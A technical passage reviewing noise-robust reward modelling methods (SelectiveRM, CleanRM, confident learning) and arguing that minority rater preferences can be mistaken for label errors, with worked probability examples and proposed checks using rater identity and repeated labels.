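5. Update the reward model to reduce the label losses of those matches, then return to step 2.

The embeddings stay frozen for the same reason as in the graph penalty: otherwise training could lower the cost by moving them.

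The researchers set κ to 1 minus the flip rate estimated by Cleanlab, a software library for confident learning. SelectiveRM therefore selects which labels to drop, but how many it drops depends on another detector. If 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and Cleanlab estimates 3,000, SelectiveRM will drop at least 1,000 correct labels. In the researchers' tests, accuracy was highest when κ was close to the true share of correct labels.

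### When the method only drops high losses

For example, three similar responses are each at a squared distance of 0.1 from the others. The model predicts that they are good with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, but response 2 is labeled "bad".

| Recorded label | Prediction for response 1 (0.6) | Prediction for response 2 (0.9) | Prediction for response 3 (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1, good | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
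| Response 2, bad | 1.02 | 2.30 | 1.71 |
| Response 3, good | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The diagonal holds the ordinary losses, because a response is at distance zero from itself. They add up to 3.04. Full transport lowers the total to 1.44 by exchanging the labels of responses 1 and 2. If the label on response 2 was a mistake, training now pushes response 2 in the right direction and response 1 in the wrong one.

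Partial transport with κ = 2/3 drops the "bad" label, and its plan has a transport cost of 0.43. The model trains on response 2 with the label from response 1 and on response 3 with its own label, and it gets no update from response 1 in this round. A method that drops the example with the highest loss would discard the same label, but would then train on responses 1 and 3. So SelectiveRM can replace a suspect label with a neighbour's as well as discard it.

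If the responses are instead farther apart, at a squared distance of 5, each label has its lowest transport cost when matched to the prediction for its own response. The solver drops the label with the highest loss and keeps the others matched to their own predictions. Whenever every label's lowest-cost match is its own prediction, SelectiveRM reduces exactly to dropping the labels with the highest losses. Neighbours can then affect the choice only through the reward model, which tends to give similar responses similar predictions.

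Full transport swaps the labels of two responses with opposite labels only if the reward (the model's output before the logistic function) of the one labelled "bad" is higher by more than twice the squared distance between their embeddings. In the example, the reward difference is 1.79 and twice the squared distance is 0.2. But two 4,096-entry embeddings that differ by 0.1 in every entry have a squared distance of about 41, so a swap would require a reward difference of about 82. The paper describes no rescaling of the distances that would prevent this.

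Small batches also make exchanges less likely. The researchers found little benefit from batches larger than 512. By their count, HelpSteer has about 28,000 responses, so a batch of 512 would contain on average only 0.18 of a given response's ten nearest neighbours.

Dropping comparisons with high loss can still remove wrong labels. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models have difficulty fitting noisy preferences, which cause sharp fluctuations during training. However, a correct label on an unusual comparison can also be hard to fit.

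### What the risk bound covers

The theory behind SelectiveRM limits the reward model's loss against the true labels, counting only the examples that the plan keeps. This loss is at most the partial transport cost plus a term for the wrong labels that remain. If r*_i is the true label, the proof starts from the triangle inequality:

ℓ(p_i, r*_i) ≤ ℓ(p_i, p_j) + ℓ(p_j, r_i) + ℓ(r_i, r*_i)

The proof bounds ℓ(p_i, p_j) by assuming that the reward model is Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs for two embeddings differ by at most K times the distance between them. The term ℓ(p_j, r_i) is the label part of the transport cost, and ℓ(r_i, r*_i) is the error in the recorded label.

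*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also assumes that the true preference is Lipschitz. For labels of 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of K = 2 would mean that responses with opposite true labels are at least 0.5 apart. The proof never uses this assumption, so the bound can hold even when an embedding mixes good and bad responses so that errors cannot be detected by comparing neighbours.

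The bound does not fully apply to the method as trained. It requires a symmetric, bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, and cross-entropy has none of these properties. The proof also uses plain distance, while the algorithm uses squared distance, which is smaller for close neighbours.

Lowering κ also shrinks the bound automatically, because both sides of the inequality include only the matched examples. If every example has a loss of 1, a quota of 0.8 reduces the total from 1 to 0.8 without removing any errors. The researchers argue that the kept labels contain far fewer errors because wrong labels have a higher transport cost, but they do not prove it.

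### Tests on ratings with inserted errors

The researchers used three datasets of rated responses: HelpSteer (helpfulness from 0 to 4), UltraFeedback (overall scores from 1 to 10) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm from 0 to 3). They treated the original ratings as correct because Cleanlab flagged few of them, and converted them to binary labels using a threshold. The threshold is the mean according to the main text, but the median according to the appendix. If the mean were 2.8 and the median 3, every response rated 3 would be labelled good using the mean and bad using the median.

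The main comparison used data with 20% of the training and validation labels flipped and the test labels unchanged. The paper is motivated by instance-dependent noise, where the probability of an error varies with the example's content, but it describes the inserted flips only by a rate for each class. Every method trained a small three-layer network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model based on Llama 3.

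The table shows mean squared error on the test labels. The first row follows from the reported R², the share of variance a model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average label | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching, which drops high losses | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE, the strongest rival | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
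| Full transport, label loss only | 0.079 | 0.118 | 0.078 |
| Full transport with embedding distance | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport, label loss only | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM (partial, with embedding distance) | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE was only 0.001 to 0.005. The researchers don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs. On HelpSteer, ILDE had a lower mean absolute error than SelectiveRM (0.077 against 0.087).

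Random flips also appear easy to find in HelpSteer. An average-label error of 0.09 implies that only about 10% of the binary test labels belong to the smaller class. If the training labels have the same balance, about 69% of the labels recorded in the smaller class are wrong after 20% of each class is flipped. Flagging every label recorded in that class would catch 90% of the flips without using an embedding.

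The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models with GRPO. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the share of safe responses to harmful prompts:

| Language model | Test | Ordinary reward model | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FFT | 0.217 | 0.255 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.684 |
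| LLaMA2-7B | HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| LLaMA2-7B | FFT | 0.784 | 0.808 | 0.820 |
| LLaMA2-7B | DAN | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.795 |

Most of the gains are small. The evaluation used 2,000 prompts from HarmBench, so a score near 0.73 has a standard error of about one percentage point. These scores also don't measure helpfulness, since a model that refused every request would score 1.

### What the ablation says about neighbours

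Partial transport without the embedding distance produced 84 to 90% of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training. Adding the distance lowered the error by 0.002 on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback and 0.005 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving labels out.

The ablation also gives some evidence that SelectiveRM does more than drop high losses. If every label stayed with its own prediction, full transport with embedding distance would be the same as ordinary training. Its error on HelpSteer was 0.067, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training, so labels must have moved between responses unless the two runs differed in some other way.

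The variants without embedding distance are harder to explain. With no penalty for moving a label to a different response, the solver can assign the "good" labels to the responses that the model already scores highest, so shuffling the labels within a batch would not change the loss. The method could still learn a little from batches that contain more good responses, and the embeddings come from a reward model that may already separate good from bad. Even so, 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF is surprisingly good for a loss that doesn't depend on which response received which label. The researchers' code may have kept each label with its own response in the partial variant, which would make that variant a plain high-loss filter.

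None of these results measures detection directly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives no precision or recall for the dropped labels, even in its appendix, although the researchers inserted the flips and so knew which labels were wrong. It varies the flip rate, quota, learning rate and batch size, but measures only the final model's accuracy. The closest it comes to measuring detection is an illustration on synthetic points, where a quota of 0.6 excludes every noisy point.

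A team could measure detection by saving the transport plans and checking which labels are unmatched. Label i is unmatched if Σ_j T_ij is zero. Whether a label is matched can change as the model trains, so the team should record how often each label goes unmatched in the later rounds.

### CleanRM: estimating an error rate for each example

*CleanRM*, released in October 2026 by a team with the same lead author, uses optimal transport to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It needs a small set of trusted labels. For each response x, a network estimates two error rates: μ(x), the chance that a truly good response gets the label "bad", and ν(x), the chance that a truly bad one gets the label "good". The method then converts each recorded label r into an estimate of the true label:

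estimate = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a label of 1 becomes 1.17 and a label of 0 becomes −0.5. These values are correct on average. A truly good response is labeled "good" 90% of the time, so its average is 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 1. The average for a truly bad response is 0.

CleanRM uses full transport to match these estimates to the trusted labels. As in SelectiveRM, the cost adds squared embedding distance to the difference between labels, but CleanRM rescales both parts within each batch so that neither dominates. It adjusts the error rates to make the transport cheaper, then uses them to correct the reward model's loss. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the losses for labels of 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

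- for a recorded 1: ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a recorded 0: ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

In the example, a recorded 1 has a loss of 1.17ℓ₁ − 0.17ℓ₀. If the error rates are right, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true label. The correction becomes unstable when labels are nearly random, because the denominator approaches zero. If μ and ν sum to 0.9, the correction multiplies every loss difference by ten.

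It is less clear that the transport step finds the right rates. The formula above turns a recorded 1 into 1 or more and a recorded 0 into 0 or less, so raising either error rate can only move the estimates farther from the trusted labels, which are all 0 or 1. Before rescaling, the transport cost is therefore lowest when the network estimates no errors. Rescaling weakens this effect, but it is not obvious why the network would then learn the true rates. The proof avoids the problem by averaging over responses with the same true label, which the algorithm cannot do for the noisy data because their true labels are unknown.

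The researchers simulated errors whose rates depended on a separate reward model's score for each response. They therefore knew the true error rates, but they do not compare their estimated rates with them. Replacing the individual rates with a single global rate lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100.

### Comparing the two methods

*CleanRM* includes SelectiveRM among its baselines. The results below come from that comparison.

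| | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | None | 5% of the training data |
| Treatment of suspect labels | Drops or moves them | Keeps them and corrects the loss |
| Assumption about nearby responses | Their true preferences are similar | Both true labels occur |
| When it solves transport problems | Throughout reward model training | While estimating error rates |
| R² on HelpSteer | 0.286 | 0.343 |
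| R² on UltraFeedback | 0.458 | 0.483 |
| R² on PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.769 | 0.803 |

For binary labels, SelectiveRM and CleanRM rely on conflicting assumptions about neighbouring responses. SelectiveRM works best when responses that are close together have the same true label. The theory behind CleanRM requires both labels in every small neighbourhood, because if all the responses there are truly good, their labels can't be used to estimate how often raters approve of bad ones.

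CleanRM had a lower squared error on all three datasets, but its mean absolute error was higher on HelpSteer (0.163 against 0.119) and UltraFeedback (0.204 against 0.161). Its reward models also led to safer language models. With Qwen3-8B, its HarmBench score was 0.794, compared with 0.727 for SelectiveRM and 0.665 for ordinary training.

Trusted labels alone do not explain CleanRM's lead. TrainRef, the strongest rival that also used them, beat SelectiveRM by only 0.002 to 0.012 in R². However, the trusted labels in this experiment were the originals from before the researchers inserted errors, so they were perfect by construction. Real ones would be expensive and would contain some mistakes. Checking 5% of 100,000 preference pairs means checking 5,000 pairs, or collecting 15,000 judgements if three raters check each one. A smaller set may be enough. On UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped,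 R² stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the trusted labels.

SelectiveRM avoids this labelling cost but has to solve a transport problem at every training step, which, according to its paper, may limit its use on very large datasets. CleanRM trains an additional network, then trains the reward model without solving any more transport problems.

CleanRM does not flag labels, but a team could use its error rates to do so. If p is the probability that a response is truly good, the probability that its "good" label is wrong is

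(1 − p)ν / (p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)ν)

With p = 0.2, μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, this is 57%. The team should first insert some errors of its own and check that the estimated rates match.

Neither method has been adapted to preference pairs, and CleanRM leaves this for future work. One could adapt SelectiveRM by replacing each response's embedding with the pair's difference vector d and letting the label record whether the first response won. To allow for swapped responses, the cost could be the lower of the total computed with ‖d_i − d_j‖² and the recorded label and the total computed with ‖d_i + d_j‖² and the reversed label.

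## Why genuine disagreement can look like error

Neighbour votes, smoothness penalties and partial transport all treat a label as suspect when it contradicts the labels on similar comparisons. A rater with a considered minority preference also produces such labels. If three quarters of raters like short answers to everyday questions and one quarter like long ones, these methods will tend to flag the second group's labels even if nobody has made a mistake.

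### One set of labels, several explanations

Take a group of comparisons so similar that each rater would answer all of them the same way. A share h of raters prefer the first response, and the rest prefer the second. Each label then flips with probability e, whichever response the rater prefers. A label favours the first response if a rater who prefers it records that correctly, or if a rater who prefers the second makes a mistake:

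P(label favours the first response) = h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e

With h = 0.75 and no errors, this probability is 0.75. With h = 1 and e = 0.25, it is also 0.75. Many values in between give the same result:

| Flip rate e | Share h who prefer the first response | Labels favouring the first response | Share of the other labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 75% | 16% |
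| 0.15 | 0.86 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 75% | 100% |

Collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish disagreement from error. If each label comes from a different anonymous rater, then under every row of the table the labels are independent and favour the first response 75% of the time. With a million labels, we could estimate the 75% very precisely, but the labels would still fit every row. More neighbours don't help either, because even a perfect neighbour only adds another label of the same kind.

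Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022), which studies populations whose members rank items differently, calls a parameter identifiable if the probabilities determine it, even if estimating it is statistically or computationally hard. Here h and e are not identifiable because there is only one probability to determine both.

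Methods that estimate a flip rate from neighbours avoid this problem by assuming that each neighbourhood has one true answer. In the group above, two labels agree with probability a = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The formula for the flip rate, (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, then gives 25%, even if every label is correct. Zhu, Song and Liu's equations for three neighbouring labels also give 25%.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also attributes some disagreement to near-ties, where raters have no strict preference but must pick a response. If half of the raters firmly prefer the first response and the other half toss a coin, the first response again wins 75% of the time. The paper argues that even a very good estimator cannot distinguish between these kinds of disagreement using anonymous two-way labels. A team needs different data, such as repeated labels or the identity of each rater. The paper does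 not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects a legitimate difference in values.

The labels do limit the flip rate e. If e is below one half, it can't exceed the share of labels that favour the less popular response. If e is also the same for every comparison, the comparisons with the most agreement set the limit for all the others. Suppose 96% of labels agree on simple arithmetic questions. Then e is at most 0.04, and at most 12% of the minority labels in the 75% group are errors. But raters probably make more mistakes when comparing two long essays than when checking a sum. If so, the limit from the arithmetic questions doesn't apply to the essays.

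### What a flag means in settled and contested regions

If we did know h and e, we could calculate how likely a minority label is to be an error. Such a label appears either when a rater who shares the majority preference makes a mistake or when a dissenter reports their preference correctly. The probability that it is an error is

eh / (eh + (1 − e)(1 − h))

The table applies this to 1,000 labels in a settled region and 1,000 in a contested one, both with a 10% flip rate. The last two rows use the stricter rule of flagging a label only if three or fewer of its ten neighbours support it.

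| | Settled region, h = 0.95 | Contested region, h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority labels | 140 | 420 |
| Errors among them | 95 (68%) | 60 (14%) |
| Labels with at most three supporters | 134 | 181 |
| Errors among them | 91 (68%) | 23 (13%) |

In the settled region, a flag is a good reason to ask someone to recheck the label. In the contested region, about six out of seven minority labels reflect considered preferences, and the stricter rule doesn't make a flagged label more likely to be an error. It also misses most of the errors there, partly because 40 of the 100 errors favour the more popular response.

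A minority label is more likely to be an error than a considered preference only if the share of raters who dissent, 1 − h, is smaller than the flip rate. With a flip rate of 10%, more than 90% of raters must share the majority preference, so more than 82% of the recorded labels must agree. The earlier calculation, which gave a label with three supporters a 94% chance of being wrong, assumed that no raters dissented.

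### How confident learning treats a minority preference

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method behind Cleanlab, the software that supplied the flip rates for SelectiveRM. It uses a classifier's predictions instead of a neighbour vote:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with different parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
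2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Flag an example if the classifier gives a different class a probability at or above that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, use the most probable one.

A separate threshold for each class prevents a classifier that is overconfident about one class from assigning too many examples to it. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error under certain conditions. They assume that each example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. They also note that, without some condition on the predictions, nobody can tell label errors from model errors.

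Contested preferences break the assumption of one true label. Suppose raters favour the first response by 75 to 25 on half of the comparisons and the second by 75 to 25 on the other half, and nobody makes a mistake. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives the popular response a probability of 0.75 each time. The threshold for each class is then

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

For every minority label, the classifier gives the other response a probability of 0.75, which is above the threshold. Confident learning therefore flags all the minority labels, a quarter of the dataset, although none of them is wrong. A better classifier would not change this, because these predictions are already as accurate as they can be.

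Human checks of real flags point to a similar problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten image, text and audio datasets, then had five crowd workers check each flagged example. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. By that rule, 51% of flags were right on average, with a range from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips.

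Some of these confirmed errors are examples on which the workers could not agree. For IMDB, a set of film reviews with positive or negative labels, the workers did not support 725 of 1,310 flagged labels. A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 cases, or 13% of the flags. In the other 552, no answer won a majority, and many of these reviews may be mixed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning identifies and those that people recognise.

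### Can flagged shares be read as error rates?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports how many labels Cleanlab flags in five public datasets. One of them, SHP, contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Items | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
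| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These shares are poor estimates of the error rate, although the paper calls them "estimated noise ratios" and describes the highest as severe corruption.

A weak classifier flags many labels even when they are good. If its predictions vary slightly around 0.5 and are unrelated to the labels, it will flag about half of a balanced dataset. The flagged share of SHP is close to half. The flagged share of HH-RLHF is close to the 38 to 42% of held-out labels that Galatolo and Beloucif's probes got wrong. Both flagged shares may mainly reflect how hard the labels are to predict. The paper does not name the classifier it used or report its accuracy, so readers can't check this.

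How the researchers labelled the items could also inflate the shares. SelectiveRM works on single responses, but HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons, and the paper does not explain how the researchers converted them. The public training set of HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons, exactly half of 321,600, so they probably labelled each chosen response "good" and each rejected one "bad", much as Zhu, Wang and colleagues did in their audit. If half of all responses are good and the pairs are random, a quarter of these labels would be wrong even if raters never made mistakes.

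The low shares are not reliable estimates of the error rate either. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the classifier predicts how severe the harm in one response is, which is probably easier than predicting which of two acceptable answers someone will like. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, which may apply its own standards fairly consistently. A low share shows that the classifier can learn the pattern in the labels, but that pattern can include mistakes that raters make consistently, so the true error rate may be well above 1.44%.

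If a team set SelectiveRM's quota from these estimates, it would discard 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, probably including many considered preferences.

### What raters disagree about

The best evidence on the causes of disagreement in preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences*. Zhang and colleagues had the individual labels for about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, each labeled by four raters, and 12,000 in HelpSteer2, each labeled by three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, but left out pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

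The researchers built their list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded another 50 from each to measure their agreement, which gave a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below don't add up to 100%. The table leaves out the rarer categories.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
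| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a database server. A careful rater could prefer either the response that describes the server's qualities in the first person or the one that shows a command prompt and waits for input.

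Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite the study as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements. The table doesn't support that figure, because its last row counts mistakes in the responses and no row counts raters' mistakes.

The 39% doesn't rule out errors either. If all four raters agreed on every pair but each label had a 12% chance of flipping, their labels would differ on about 40% of pairs. This is a rough comparison, because the study excluded ties and slight preferences. The study shows that raters often had good reasons to disagree, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

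The researchers also tested whether reward models can be used to identify contested comparisons. They ranked pairs by the difference in reward, taking a smaller difference to indicate more disagreement. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks above a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that learned from every rater's label and predicted a range of ratings did better, but their best score was only 0.65.

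A large predicted margin is therefore not enough to show that a region is settled. Asking a language model to judge the pair may not help either. On MultiPref, the judge the researchers tested picked a winner on 73.8% of pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed.

### When to keep disagreement and when to apply one standard

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake. They say language researchers first treated differences between labels as noise, then as a signal that could improve their models. They want researchers to now treat these differences as part of the human values that preference data is meant to record. They compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. If some raters value brevity and others value detail, removing the smaller group misrepresents the population, just as deleting unpopular answers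 would distort a survey.

One example comes from a task that researchers once considered objective. A hundred people judged whether the claim that technological advances come in waves implies that advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two thought it did, 17 thought it left the question open and one saw a contradiction. The person who saw a contradiction may well have made a mistake, but the 17 have a sensible reading, since a general trend need not hold in every field. We can tell this only by reading the statements, because the counts would be the same if the 17 had misunderstood the instructions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating error from genuine variation remains difficult.

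This argument is strongest for matters of taste, such as length, format and tone, and weaker when one answer is false. Suppose 40% of raters prefer a confident response that gives the wrong dose of a drug. If they understood the task and paid attention, their labels are not corrupted, but a developer still has good reason not to train on them. Identifying those labels requires checking the dose rather than taking a neighbour vote, because the majority could also prefer the wrong dose.

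Other situations require a single decision even though people reasonably disagree. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling but can publish dissenting opinions with it. A developer could likewise train a model to follow one rule and keep the individual labels on file.

Safety rules can make minority labels more important. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible policy of refusing a request if anyone thinks complying would be unsafe. If one rater in four considers a response dangerous, that policy requires a refusal. A neighbour vote would tend to flag that rater's label as an error, and deleting it would remove the evidence the policy depends on.

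## Using rater identity, repeated labels and explanations to tell error from disagreement

Anonymous labels show how many raters chose the less popular response, but not why. A team can learn more by asking the same rater twice, recording who gave each label, or having raters write down their reasons and review them later.

### What each kind of evidence adds

Take again the group of similar comparisons in which 75% of labels favour the first response. Suppose a rater with a settled preference judges one of them twice, and each label flips independently with probability e. The two labels then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², as they would for two raters who share a true answer. This doesn't depend on h, the share of raters who prefer the first response, because the rater has the same preference both times. Repeats therefore distinguish explanations that fit the anonymous labels equally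 well:

| Flip rate e | Share h who prefer the first response | Labels favouring the first response | Raters who repeat their own label | Raters who choose the second response again after choosing it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 75% | 90.5% | 81% |
| 0.15 | 0.86 | 75% | 74.5% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |

If 90.5% of 400 repeated labels match, the estimated flip rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

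Repeated labels only reveal mistakes that raters don't make again. Someone who misread the instructions will probably give the same wrong answer twice, and someone who remembers their first answer may copy it. Repeated labels can also make near-ties look like mistakes. A rater who has no preference and picks at random will contradict themselves half the time without making a mistake, so the 5% would include some ties.

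Asking several raters about one pair measures how contested it is, but does not separate h from e. Rater identities help if the same people also labelled similar pairs. Different raters will dissent each time if the dissent comes from random slips, while the same raters will keep dissenting if it comes from preferences, as in the last column of the table. A rater's labels on neighbouring pairs are approximate repeated labels that the team already has.

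Written reasons can expose mistakes that a rater makes every time. A rater who writes "this one is kinder" when the task was to pick the more harmful response has evidently misunderstood the question.

### The two-way check

A team can use these ideas to check the labels in any dataset with rater identities. For each label, the team finds the nearest pairs, as in an ordinary neighbour vote, but counts the same rater's labels separately from everyone else's. Each of the other raters gets one vote, so that a prolific rater doesn't outweigh the rest.

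| | Other raters' labels support it | Other raters' labels contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| **The rater's own labels support it** | No sign of a problem | Probably disagreement: keep the label |
| **The rater's own labels contradict it** | Unclear: ask the rater again | Probably an error: review the label |

Suppose that for everyday questions, three quarters of raters prefer short answers, one quarter prefer long ones, and 10% of labels flip at random. Suppose also that a rater's preference on a nearby pair has a 0.9 probability of matching their preference on the pair being checked. Their recorded label on the nearby pair then matches their preference on the checked pair with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

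One rater chose a long answer. The label is wrong if they prefer short answers and slipped, and right if they prefer long answers and didn't. Before anyone looks at the rater's other labels, the odds of an error are

(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.9) = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%. Now suppose that the same rater chose the short answer on four of five nearby pairs. This record multiplies the odds by (0.82 / 0.18)³, or about 95, and raises the probability of an error to 97%. If the rater chose the long answer on four of the five, the record divides the odds by 95, and the probability falls to 0.4%.

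The same calculation works for a rater who chose the short answer, starting from odds of 1/27. The last column uses a weaker embedding, in which the rater's preferences on neighbouring pairs match only 70% of the time.

| Label | Rater's labels on five nearby pairs | The label conflicts with | Probability of error, 90% match | Probability of error, 70% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 long, 1 short | Other raters | 0.4% | 4% |
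| Long | 1 long, 4 short | Other raters and own record | 97% | 71% |
| Short | 4 long, 1 short | Own record | 78% | 21% |
| Short | 1 long, 4 short | Neither | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

An ordinary neighbour vote would tend to pass the "short" label from a rater who usually prefers long answers, because most labels nearby agree with it. The label is probably a slip under the better embedding but probably correct under the weaker one, perhaps because the long answer contained a mistake that the embedding didn't capture. The team should therefore ask the rater again without showing them their first answer. If the probability of an error starts at 78%, a second "short" would lower it to 28% and a "long" would raise it to 97%.

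The example assumes that the five labels are independent and that the team knows how many raters prefer each kind of answer. A bigger practical problem is that raters often label too few similar pairs. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiPref's training data comes from 227 raters. With four labels on each pair, each rater gave about 176 labels on average. If pairs were assigned at random, a rater labelled on average fewer than one of a pair's 50 nearest neighbours. Finding five of that rater's labels would mean searching the nearest 280 or so pairs, many of which may not be similar at all. A team collecting new data can avoid this by giving each rater several related comparisons, mixed in with others so that the rater is less likely to copy an earlier answer.

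The check also fails when a rater is consistently mistaken. If a rater reverses the instructions for every harmlessness comparison, their labels are consistent with each other but contradict everyone else's, which looks exactly like a minority preference. If all the raters share the mistake, the check finds no conflict.

### What repeated ratings have found

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions about which they had no opinion. They sort responses into four categories:

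| Category | What happens | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater is confused or inattentive, or the task is faulty | Fix the task or screen raters |
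| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may not be firm yet | Train on it, and preserve differences between raters |

Only measurement artifacts are clearly corrupted labels. A non-attitude is more like a near-tie, and correcting it would replace one arbitrary answer with another.

The researchers first looked for inconsistency in PRISM, whose raters score single responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one rater had scored responses to two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. But the prompt and response were both identical in only 65 of the 136. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response better.

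When the researchers also required the same model, 44 cases remained, which they classified by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A typical measurement artifact was a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The same rater had scored that response 1 elsewhere.

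The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They treat this as support for their categories, but the reasoning is partly circular because generic content was one of the signs they used to identify a non-attitude. The 44 cases also don't give an error rate, because the researchers chose them for their inconsistent scores. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each category is among consistent responses.

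Scores for single responses may also be less stable than choices between two responses, because a rater who scores generously one day and harshly another can still prefer the same response on both days.

Their other test is closer to a neighbour check. PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. Using a general text encoder, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. Across these pairs and 100 raters, there were 673 cases where the same rater had scored both prompts. They read the prompts and judged three pairs equivalent and four not equivalent. In one of those four, a question about gaining the trust of children under 12 should be rated more harmful than one about teenagers.

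| | Equivalent prompts | Non-equivalent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 281 | 392 |
| What counts as strongly inconsistent | Scores more than 30 points apart | The less harmful prompt scores over 15 points higher |
| Strongly inconsistent cases | 47 (16.7%) | 31 (7.9%) |

The strongly inconsistent cases together make up 11.6% of the total. The paper defines "consistent" for non-equivalent prompts in two incompatible ways, once as a difference of at most 15 points in the right direction and once as a difference of more than 15, but this share is the same under both definitions.

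In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another, which is hard to explain as a considered judgement. Other differences are easier to defend. One supposedly equivalent pair consists of a question about how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app "without exploiting" its weaknesses and a request for "detailed steps" without that condition. A careful rater could find the second more harmful. Because there are only three equivalent pairs, one doubtful pair can change the result considerably.

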